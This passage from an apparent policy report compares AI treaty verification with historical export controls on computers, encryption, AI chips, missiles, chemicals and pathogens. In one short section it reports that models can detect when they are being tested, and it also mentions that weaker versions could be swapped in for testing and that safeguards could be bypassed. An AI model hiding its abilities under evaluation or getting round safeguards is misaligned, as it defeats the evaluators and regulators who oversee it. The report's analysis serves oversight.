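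Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. Baker is cautiously optimistic overall, and concludes that with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty would be no harder than nuclear problems that governments have already solved. This conclusion covers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that someone will develop secure and affordable hardware checks. Three years later, Ansari found that the most important of those checks still had no working prototypes.

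The Alva Myrdal Centre compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of existing approaches. But AI inspectors would not have the forty years that nuclear inspectors had, because AI is changing much faster than uranium enrichment did.

### Inspecting without learning secrets

A data centre holds customers' private data and expensive model weights. An inspector with full access could steal them or leave a way for someone else to steal them. Fear of losing trade secrets has blocked inspections before. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a plan to verify the treaty that bans biological weapons. He would therefore limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centres, where they would check only whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features.

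Arms inspectors have found ways to check compliance without learning design secrets. Under the New START treaty, Russia and the United States opened the front ends of their missiles but put soft covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how enriched a gas is without learning how the centrifuge works. This is harder for AI, because inspectors may need to see the code itself to tell whether a training run broke the rules.

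One possible solution is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a chip that can confirm which program ran without revealing the program or its data. The H100 has one, but Ansari notes that it does not work across many chips at once, and the largest models train on thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the developer had complied, though they call this speculative. Both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, so each would want to examine it first.

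An opponent who owns a chip can take it apart and tamper with any device on it. Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, as breaking an IAEA seal does. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical. It would do better to hide a flaw at the design stage or in the factory, so that every chip of that type would have it.

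### A test result is not a physical quantity

Even accurate figures for chips and compute would not measure a model's abilities. Rost considers this the main reason the IAEA's methods do not transfer easily to AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as clever as the people who built the plant. An AI model that fails a test, however, may still have the ability being tested. In research that Rost cites, models detected when they were being tested, with up to 80 percent accuracy.

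This objection is decisive against a treaty that would certify models as safe in the way the IAEA certifies that material is present. It matters less for a rule that gets stricter when a model passes a test of a dangerous skill. An inspector could record that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the Zero Energy network without having a theory of intelligence.

The inspector would also need to confirm that the tested model is the one released, since a developer could submit a weaker version for testing. Comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights would reveal a substitution. In principle, a secure enclave could also certify that a particular test ran on particular weights and gave a particular score, without revealing the weights to anyone. Ansari classes this use of enclaves as still needing research.

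The UK has some of the best testers, but it too gives them no legal right to test models. Its AISI examines models only when developers agree, and Rost points out that it cannot demand access or stop a release. The proposed SAFE AI Act would create both powers in the United States. Evaluators under the Act could check a model's level well before any international agency could, if they could run the model with its AI safeguards off.

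## What happened to limits on computers, encryption and missiles?

Governments have often tried to control a technology with a single performance number, setting strict rules above it and light ones below. American officials repeatedly had to raise their limit on computers and eventually gave up their limit on encryption, because ordinary products exceeded both. The limit on missiles has lasted since 1987, largely because it is based on the weight of an early nuclear warhead, which doesn't change. The limits on AI chips are more like the limits on computers than the one on missiles.

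| Control | Number | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, from 1992 | 195 million operations a second at first | Keep rivals' weapons designers from getting supercomputers | The US raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in ten years |
| AI chips, from 2022 | A processing score of 4,800 at first | Slow China's progress in advanced AI | Chips designed to fit the limit, smuggling, and a partial relaxation in 2026 |
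| Encryption, 1992 to 2000 | 40-bit keys | Let American agencies read foreign messages | The US dropped the limit, but weak modes survived in software |
| Missiles, from 1987 | 500 kg carried 300 km | Stop the spread of missiles that can carry nuclear weapons | Still in force, though looser for drones |

### Finding a limit that can work

In the early 1990s American companies needed a licence to export powerful computers, which weapons designers and code-breakers used. Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of where to set the limit. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) concluded that a limit makes sense only if three premises hold: some problems of great importance to national security require such computers, some countries of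 concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

They turned these premises into two numbers. The lower bound is the power of the best computers that nobody can keep from spreading, because companies make them in large numbers, sell them through many dealers and let buyers upgrade them without help. The upper bound is the power needed for the least demanding of the dangerous uses that lie above the lower bound. A workable limit has to fall between the two:

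lower bound ≤ limit ≤ upper bound

A limit below the lower bound burdens honest sellers and stops hardly anyone else, while one above the upper bound lets dangerous users buy what they need.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000, and a group of operational uses, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, began at about 10,000, so a limit of 6,000 would have been workable. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By then the least demanding uses in both groups would be beyond control, and officials would need to find more demanding uses to justify any limit. They recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year.

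In *Export Controls* (1998), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that the study had no data showing that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's test for when machines become too numerous to track was vague, ranging from 200 units to several thousand. The study also covered only American military uses, although the government had asked about other countries' abilities. GAO found that Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

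The auditors were right about the evidence, but the forecast was roughly correct. By the autumn of 2000 the industry expected a computer with four mass-market processors to reach about 24,000 MTOPS. Goodman and Wolcott's 1998 follow-up with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had already found that controls were still viable but much weaker, because it was increasingly hard to find a use that strongly met all three premises.

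### Ten years of rising limits

Computer controls had worked well during the Cold War. A few companies, nearly all of them American, made a small number of very large machines, and Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a rival had secretly obtained and used one.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Companies needed no licence to sell computers to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which included South America, they needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The government allowed almost no sales to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the limits changed.

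| Date | Power above which an export needed a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | Tier 3: 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | Tier 3: 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | Tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 |

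The limit doubled about once a year on average. By 2004 most new desktop computers could do 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine might have needed a licence under the 1996 rules.

Officials began basing the limit on what the industry was about to sell. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), they chose 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. The 190,000 MTOPS limit reportedly allowed exports of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

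This approach followed the lower bound and neglected the upper one. By law, the president had to report on every significant military use that a higher limit would permit. A government-sponsored study had listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report in August 2000 covered only 22. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also found fault with later justifications.

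Clustering undermined the limit even faster than new processors did. People could link many permitted computers to work on one problem. By 2000, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit that August. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. But Los Alamos officials pointed out that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, so it was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. A limit on individual AI chips has the same weakness, since developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

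Some dangerous work had never needed much computing. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and physicists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. A 1998 study by the Department of Energy found that personal computers were adequate for the simple weapons a new nuclear state could make. According to the study, faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

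Enforcement was also patchy. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million for illegal exports to Russia, where a nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained 17 American computers. In 1997 investigators found a Sun Microsystems computer at a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military, and it was returned to the United States. Congress then required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a tier 3 country. Officials could confirm where a computer was, but not how its owner used it. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer powerful enough to control.

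In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard was left, but the law required him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207. In 2006 the government replaced the MTOPS measure with weighted teraflops. Lawmakers who write a compute threshold into an AI law risk being stuck with it after it stops being useful, unless they also give someone the power to change or end it.

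### Chips designed to fit the limit

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The main measure is a processing score, which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so it scores about 15,800. The first rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

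A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia only had to make sure its chips didn't meet one of them. It slowed the data link on its A100 and H100 chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

In October 2023 the government issued tighter rules to close such loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. The new limits applied regardless of the data link and covered some weaker chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under a new threshold of 2,400.

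| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data link, gigabytes a second | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | Legal until the 2023 rules |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Legal until the 2023 rules |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, then allowed again |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted; licences possible since January 2026 |

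The H20's score understates its value because, like the early measure of computers, it reflects only one part of performance. The chip's memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model.

American policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that grouped countries into tiers, much as the 1996 computer rules had. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce certain new requirements in the rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. It also halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States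 received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its American sales of that product. The policy therefore limits the quantity of exports as well as their quality, as Hafstad's original rule for uranium did.

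The bureau wants to make sure that China's advanced computing does not exceed America's in capability or supply. Because that aim is relative, a limit set to achieve it can rise every year without failing, provided the United States stays ahead. But such a limit does not keep any particular dangerous ability out of reach, which is the purpose of a capability threshold.

### Smuggled and rented chips

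Nvidia long maintained that its most advanced chips were not reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing them. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres. Huang explained that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the investigation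 has not established whether it diverted chips.

Even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong, the case shows a weakness in how the United States checks chips after export. Nvidia was inspecting its own customer, and when it met resistance it could only refuse further sales, while the chips already delivered stayed where they were. Huang said that Nvidia has since deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system to help locate its chips. Ansari rated this kind of location check as a near-term possibility, but the system is still run by a company that profits from chip sales.

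American prosecutors broke up one $160 million smuggling network, but the total amount of smuggling is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024. The low end of that range would be a nuisance, while the high end would be enough for several of the largest training runs.

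TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country, which is simpler than smuggling. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to such companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days, so it will apply from mid-February 2027.

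Legal sales to China have stopped again, at least for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter but is no longer shipping them. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 80,000 chips, enough for a single buyer to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, exceed the limits and still face a presumption of denial.

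The two bounds from the 1995 study are likely to meet sooner in AI than they did for computers. In the 1990s, the lower bound rose as ordinary computers improved, while the upper bound stayed roughly the same because a given military use needed about as much computing as before. In AI, better algorithms also reduce the upper bound by a factor of about three each year.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100 times as much compute as someone could gather without being noticed. If the amount they could gather doubled each year, as the old computer limit did, and the amount needed stayed the same, the gap would close in about 6.6 years. If the amount needed also fell threefold a year, the gap would shrink sixfold a year and close in about 2.6 years. The starting gap is only an example, but the calculation suggests that chip limits will delay a fixed danger for less time than computer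 limits did.

### Weak keys for foreign customers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and no computer could try every 128-bit key.

For most of the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, because the government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. From 1992 software companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, so some made two versions. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most other people.

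In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days and about 120 computers to break a message encrypted with Netscape's weak export version, which used a 40-bit key. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

The government then allowed exports of 56-bit products, at first only from companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, unveiled a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to break such keys. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. At that speed it could try every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

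Foreign competition put more pressure on the limit. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Software was also hard to keep inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software. Model weights are too large to export this way, but once a developer has put them online, people in other countries can download them.

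In January 2000 the government let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much they had learned from weak keys before then, so the benefits of the earlier limits remain unknown.

Some of its harm appeared much later. Programmers had built the export modes into web servers and browsers, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which let someone who could intercept a connection trick the browser and the server into using an old export-grade key. This was a 512-bit key of a different type, which needs to be much longer for the same security. Breaking it took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable. Two months later another team published Logjam, which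 exploited a second export mode. After about a week of preparation, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. The potential victims included Americans, who were supposed to have the strong version.

### Does a weakened AI model carry the same risk?

AI companies also sell versions of different strength, as Anthropic does with Fable for the public and Mythos for approved customers. Much of the harm from weak encryption would not carry over. A weak key exposes its user's data, but a model that refuses to write an attack does not. The user does lose some help, which matters mainly to defenders who have not been approved.

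However, both arrangements put a strong and a weak mode in one product, and an attacker can try to force a switch between them. The 2015 attacks forced strong connections into the weak mode. Someone attacking an AI service would instead try to reach the strong mode, by getting around the safeguards or stealing an approved customer's account. As long as the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can control which mode is used and repair flaws quickly. By contrast, website owners had to update their software one by one, and many had left the export modes in place for 15 years.

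An open-weight model with safeguards is much closer to export-grade software. A regulator who gave it a lower grade because of those safeguards would repeat the mistake of 1992.

### A missile limit based on a warhead's weight

In 1987 the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which now has 35 members. It is an agreement among exporting countries rather than a treaty, and it has no inspectors or penalties. Members keep a common list of controlled items and apply it through their own export licensing.

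The strictest part of the list, Category I, covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A simple early nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and 300 km is about the range an attacker would need in a small theatre of war. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these exports, whatever the buyer's stated purpose, and do not export factories for making them. Category II covers less capable systems and many parts, which members consider case by case.

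The missile regime's founders set the limit where the dangerous use begins, which is the upper bound in the terms of the 1995 computer study. That bound has hardly moved, because a new nuclear state's first warhead is still heavy. The lower bound stayed well below it for decades because few countries could make large rocket engines and accurate guidance systems.

Members have to judge what a missile could do, since a designer can trade payload for range. China's M-11 could carry about 800 kg for about 280 km, short of the 300 km limit, but with a 500 kg warhead it would fly farther than that. The United States imposed sanctions after China transferred M-11 technology to Pakistan, and in 1994 China agreed that the limit should apply to a missile's "inherent capability". AI evaluators use the same principle when they test a model with its safeguards off.

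Some evidence suggests that the regime worked. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km, with help from European companies. That help became harder to get after 1987, and Argentina gave up the project in the early 1990s. The Arms Control Association also credits the regime with helping to persuade Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan to shelve or end missile or space rocket programmes. The regime deserves only some of the credit, because American pressure and changes of government played a large part in these decisions, as they did with nuclear weapons.

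The regime did much less to stop suppliers that had never joined. North Korea sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, among others. India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan went on to build missiles well above the limit. Export controls probably made those programmes slower and more expensive, but a determined state with a willing supplier could still build such missiles.

Manufacturers also designed missiles to stay just below the limit. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, while its own army's version can fly about 500 km. The BrahMos cruise missile, which India and Russia developed together, had an official range of 290 km. After India joined the regime in 2016, it tested versions that flew more than 400 km.

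These missiles are dangerous in an ordinary war, but they are poorly suited to carrying an early nuclear warhead over a long distance, so selling them was broadly consistent with the regime's aim. Nvidia's H800 was a more serious problem, because a chip below the 2022 limit could still train a leading AI model. A product designed to fit just under a limit defeats the control only if it can still do what the control is meant to prevent.

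### Too strict for large drones, too loose for small ones

The missile limit has worked less well for drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg for well over 300 km, so it belongs in Category I, although its buyers want it for surveillance and firing small missiles. The United States turned down several friendly governments that wanted large armed drones. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Egypt.

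The United States proposed a change, but it needed the members' unanimous agreement and did not get it. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km an hour as Category II, whatever their payload and range. Most cruise missiles fly at about that speed or faster, so the threshold separated them from slow aircraft such as the Reaper. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

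Small drones pose the opposite problem. Iran's Shahed-136 carries a warhead of about 50 kg for more than 1,000 km, so its payload is a tenth of the Category I limit. Russia has launched tens of thousands of these drones and its own copies at Ukraine. A limit meant for nuclear warheads does not measure the damage that large numbers of cheap weapons can do. A capability threshold for a single AI model could similarly miss the danger from many copies of a weaker one.

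The regime's unanimity rule kept its main limit stable for decades, but it also left members without an agreed way to adjust to drones, so the most powerful member reinterpreted the limit on its own. An AI agreement would face more frequent pressure to change, since models improve much faster than missiles. If it also required unanimity to change a threshold, its strongest members would probably start reinterpreting it within a few years.

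## What happened to classes of chemicals and pathogens?

Governments control most dangerous chemicals and pathogens by name, not by a performance number. They list the substances, sort them into classes and set stricter rules for the most dangerous. The lists have worked fairly well for substances that governments already knew about and that have few ordinary uses, but badly for common substances such as chlorine and for new ones. New substances have taken from two weeks to more than ten years to be listed.

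### The three chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely, and almost every country has joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply. It uses three lists, called schedules, to decide which parts of the chemical industry to watch most closely.

Under OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical may belong in Schedule 1 if it has been developed or used as a weapon, or if its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already listed. Schedule 1 chemicals also have little or no peaceful use. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, the text published by India's treaty authority, shows that past use as a weapon can also put a chemical in Schedule 3, but industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts, unlike those in Schedule 1.

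| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin, a nerve agent | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Phosgene, used to make plastics |
| A site must declare | Production above 100 g a year | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Production above 30 tonnes a year |
| Routine inspections | All declared sites | Above ten times the declaration amount | Above 200 tonnes a year |
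| National limit | 1 tonne in total | None | None |
| Exports to non-members | Banned | Banned | Allowed with a certificate of end use |

The schedules therefore grade chemicals by usefulness as well as danger. Phosgene probably caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, yet it is in the most lenient schedule because factories need it.

Quantity matters even more here than in the nuclear categories. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, a site must declare in advance if it expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year. That is 300,000 times the amount of a Schedule 1 chemical that a laboratory can make without declaring it. Concentration also matters, because a mixture with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical usually needs no declaration.

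WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the OPCW, describes how the checks work. Inspectors visit declared sites to check whether the declarations are accurate, investigate reports of chemical weapons use, and send samples to outside laboratories that must pass regular proficiency tests. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. Roughly 70 percent were at plants that made no scheduled chemicals but had equipment that might be able to make them. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

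The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of old stockpiles. Eight countries declared chemical weapons. The American broadcaster VOA reported that the OPCW had overseen the destruction of 72,118 tons, with about 127 tons then left at two American sites. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed the last declared weapon at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's extended deadline. Nuclear law has produced nothing comparable, but grading contributed little to this success because members had to destroy all their chemical weapons, regardless of which schedule the chemicals were in.

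### Novichok, chlorine and the ban by purpose

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992 and published formulas in a 2008 book, but treaty members still did not list the agents. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether such agents existed.

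In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with a discarded bottle of the poison. In November 2019 members agreed to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first addition to the schedules since the treaty began. The change took effect in June 2020.

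Ten weeks later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the list. Such a list is hard to keep complete because altering a molecule is easier than amending the treaty annex.

Both attacks were still illegal, because the treaty's ban is not limited to the chemicals in its schedules. It covers any toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace safety department, reprints the treaty's definitions, under which the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures".

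This clause matters most for chlorine. German troops used it as a weapon in 1915, so it meets the same criterion for Schedule 3 as phosgene. But factories make tens of millions of tonnes a year, much of it for plastics and some for clean drinking water. The treaty's members left it off the schedules, so a plant that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare.

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. CNN (2016) reported that all the weapons Syria had declared were gone, but quoted the OPCW's director on the "ongoing use of toxic chemicals as weapons" there. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. They also held it responsible for sarin attacks in 2017, so Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more. After President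 Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, far more than his government had declared. Iraq had likewise failed to declare some of its nuclear sites to inspectors.

The treaty's ban by purpose made the chlorine attacks illegal and gave investigators a mandate, but it did not make chlorine any harder to get. A schedule can restrict supply, but it covers only the chemicals someone has thought to list. The treaty needs both the ban and the schedules. AI law probably also needs both specific capability thresholds, to decide which models get inspected, and a general duty that covers harms nobody has listed. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is one version of such a duty.

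### Concentration limits on explosive ingredients

European Union law on the ingredients of home-made explosives is more like a limit on uranium enrichment, because it grades some chemicals by concentration. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, limits what members of the public may buy. Hydrogen peroxide, which people use to bleach hair and disinfect surfaces, has three grades.

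| Concentration of hydrogen peroxide | Rule for members of the public |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 percent | Free sale |
| Above 12 and up to 35 percent | Only with a licence, in countries that choose to issue them |
| Above 35 percent | No sale |

Businesses and other professional users can buy stronger products, but the seller must check their identity, their trade and what they want the chemical for. For several other ingredients, members of the public cannot get a licence at any concentration above the limit.

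This arrangement satisfies the first two premises of graded control fairly well. A laboratory can easily measure concentration, and most household uses need only the weak product. But checking depends on a very large number of shops and websites, whereas the IAEA deals with about 1,300 facilities. The regulation therefore requires sellers to report a suspicious purchase within 24 hours, for example when a customer cannot explain what the chemical is for or wants an unusual amount. The same duty covers a second list of common chemicals that anyone may buy in any strength.

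Most of the evidence on results concerns an earlier version of the rules, which applied from 2014. The European Commission said in 2017 that fewer of the restricted products were on general sale and that sellers were reporting more suspicious purchases. Even so, terrorists kept using home-made explosives, including in attacks in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019, according to a Commission report available on EU Monitor, a website that tracks European law.

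In 2018 the Commission's evaluation found that the rules had reduced the threat but needed strengthening. Some countries banned sales to the public, some issued licences, and some only required shops to record who bought the product. The 2019 regulation abolished the third option, added restricted chemicals and explicitly covered online marketplaces. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*, the next deadline under the law's evaluation clause was 2 February 2026.

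Nobody can count the attacks that a restriction prevented. Reports of suspicious purchases are probably more useful than concentration limits, because a report can lead police to a person, while a limit may only send that person to another shop. AI companies can similarly watch for suspicious requests to models that are below any capability threshold, as long as they run the models themselves.

### Biosafety levels and select agents

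Laboratories grade work with microbes by biosafety level, a scale that American health agencies set out in 1984. Anthropic later named its AI Safety Levels after this scale.

| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ones that do not make healthy adults ill | Ordinary benches, handwashing |
| 2 | Moderately dangerous ones, such as salmonella | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that could create a fine spray |
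| 3 | Ones that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Often fatal ones with no proven treatment or vaccine, such as Marburg virus | Suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets; a shower on the way out |

The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A technician can test a blood sample for HIV at level 2, but growing the virus in large amounts calls for level 3. The scale exists to protect staff and neighbours from accidents, so it offers little guidance on who should be allowed to have a microbe.

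The United States controls dangerous microbes and toxins through its select agent list. In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of dangerous microbes and toxins, but laboratories that already had them and never shipped them did not have to register. Under a 2002 law, anyone who possesses a listed agent must register, the FBI checks everyone with access, and inspectors visit the laboratories. The list has more than 60 entries. Since 2012 the most dangerous, including anthrax and Ebola, have been in a top tier, and laboratories that hold them must also keep assessing whether their staff are reliable.

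Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, much as small amounts of uranium fall into a lower category. Living microbes have no such exemption, because a few cells can grow into any quantity. Inspectors also cannot track microbes by quantity as they do plutonium, because someone can take a trace from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials. In this respect microbes are more like model weights than uranium, since weights can also be copied while the original stays in place.

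### The anthrax letters and the accidents of 2014

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent them. He was an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, and he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert with authorised access, and no rule about which laboratories could hold anthrax would have stopped him. The checks on individual staff partly address this risk.

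The accidents of 2014 happened in some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country. In June, staff at a high-containment laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories on the same campus, believing they had killed the bacteria. More than 70 people might have been exposed, though none became ill. CDC investigators mainly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior scientists.

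In July a government scientist in Bethesda found six vials of smallpox virus in a cold room, and tests showed that two still contained live virus. Only two laboratories, one in Georgia and one in Siberia, may keep smallpox under international agreement. The vials dated from around the 1950s, decades before the select agent list existed, and nobody had known they were there.

The CDC also disclosed that month that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu strain with a deadly one and shipped it to another laboratory, where it killed chickens. The scientist had taken 51 minutes to finish a procedure that should have taken at least 90. A year later the Defense Department found that for more than a decade an Army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax labelled as dead, and it eventually traced shipments to all 50 states.

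In the two anthrax cases, the microbe was on the list and the strict rules were in place, but staff moved a sample to a lower grade because they wrongly believed they had made it harmless. GAO counted at least 21 such failures between 2003 and 2015. AI companies make a similar judgement when they decide that safeguards have made a dangerous model fit for public release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Rules that allow a lower grade after treatment should require a test of whether the treatment worked.

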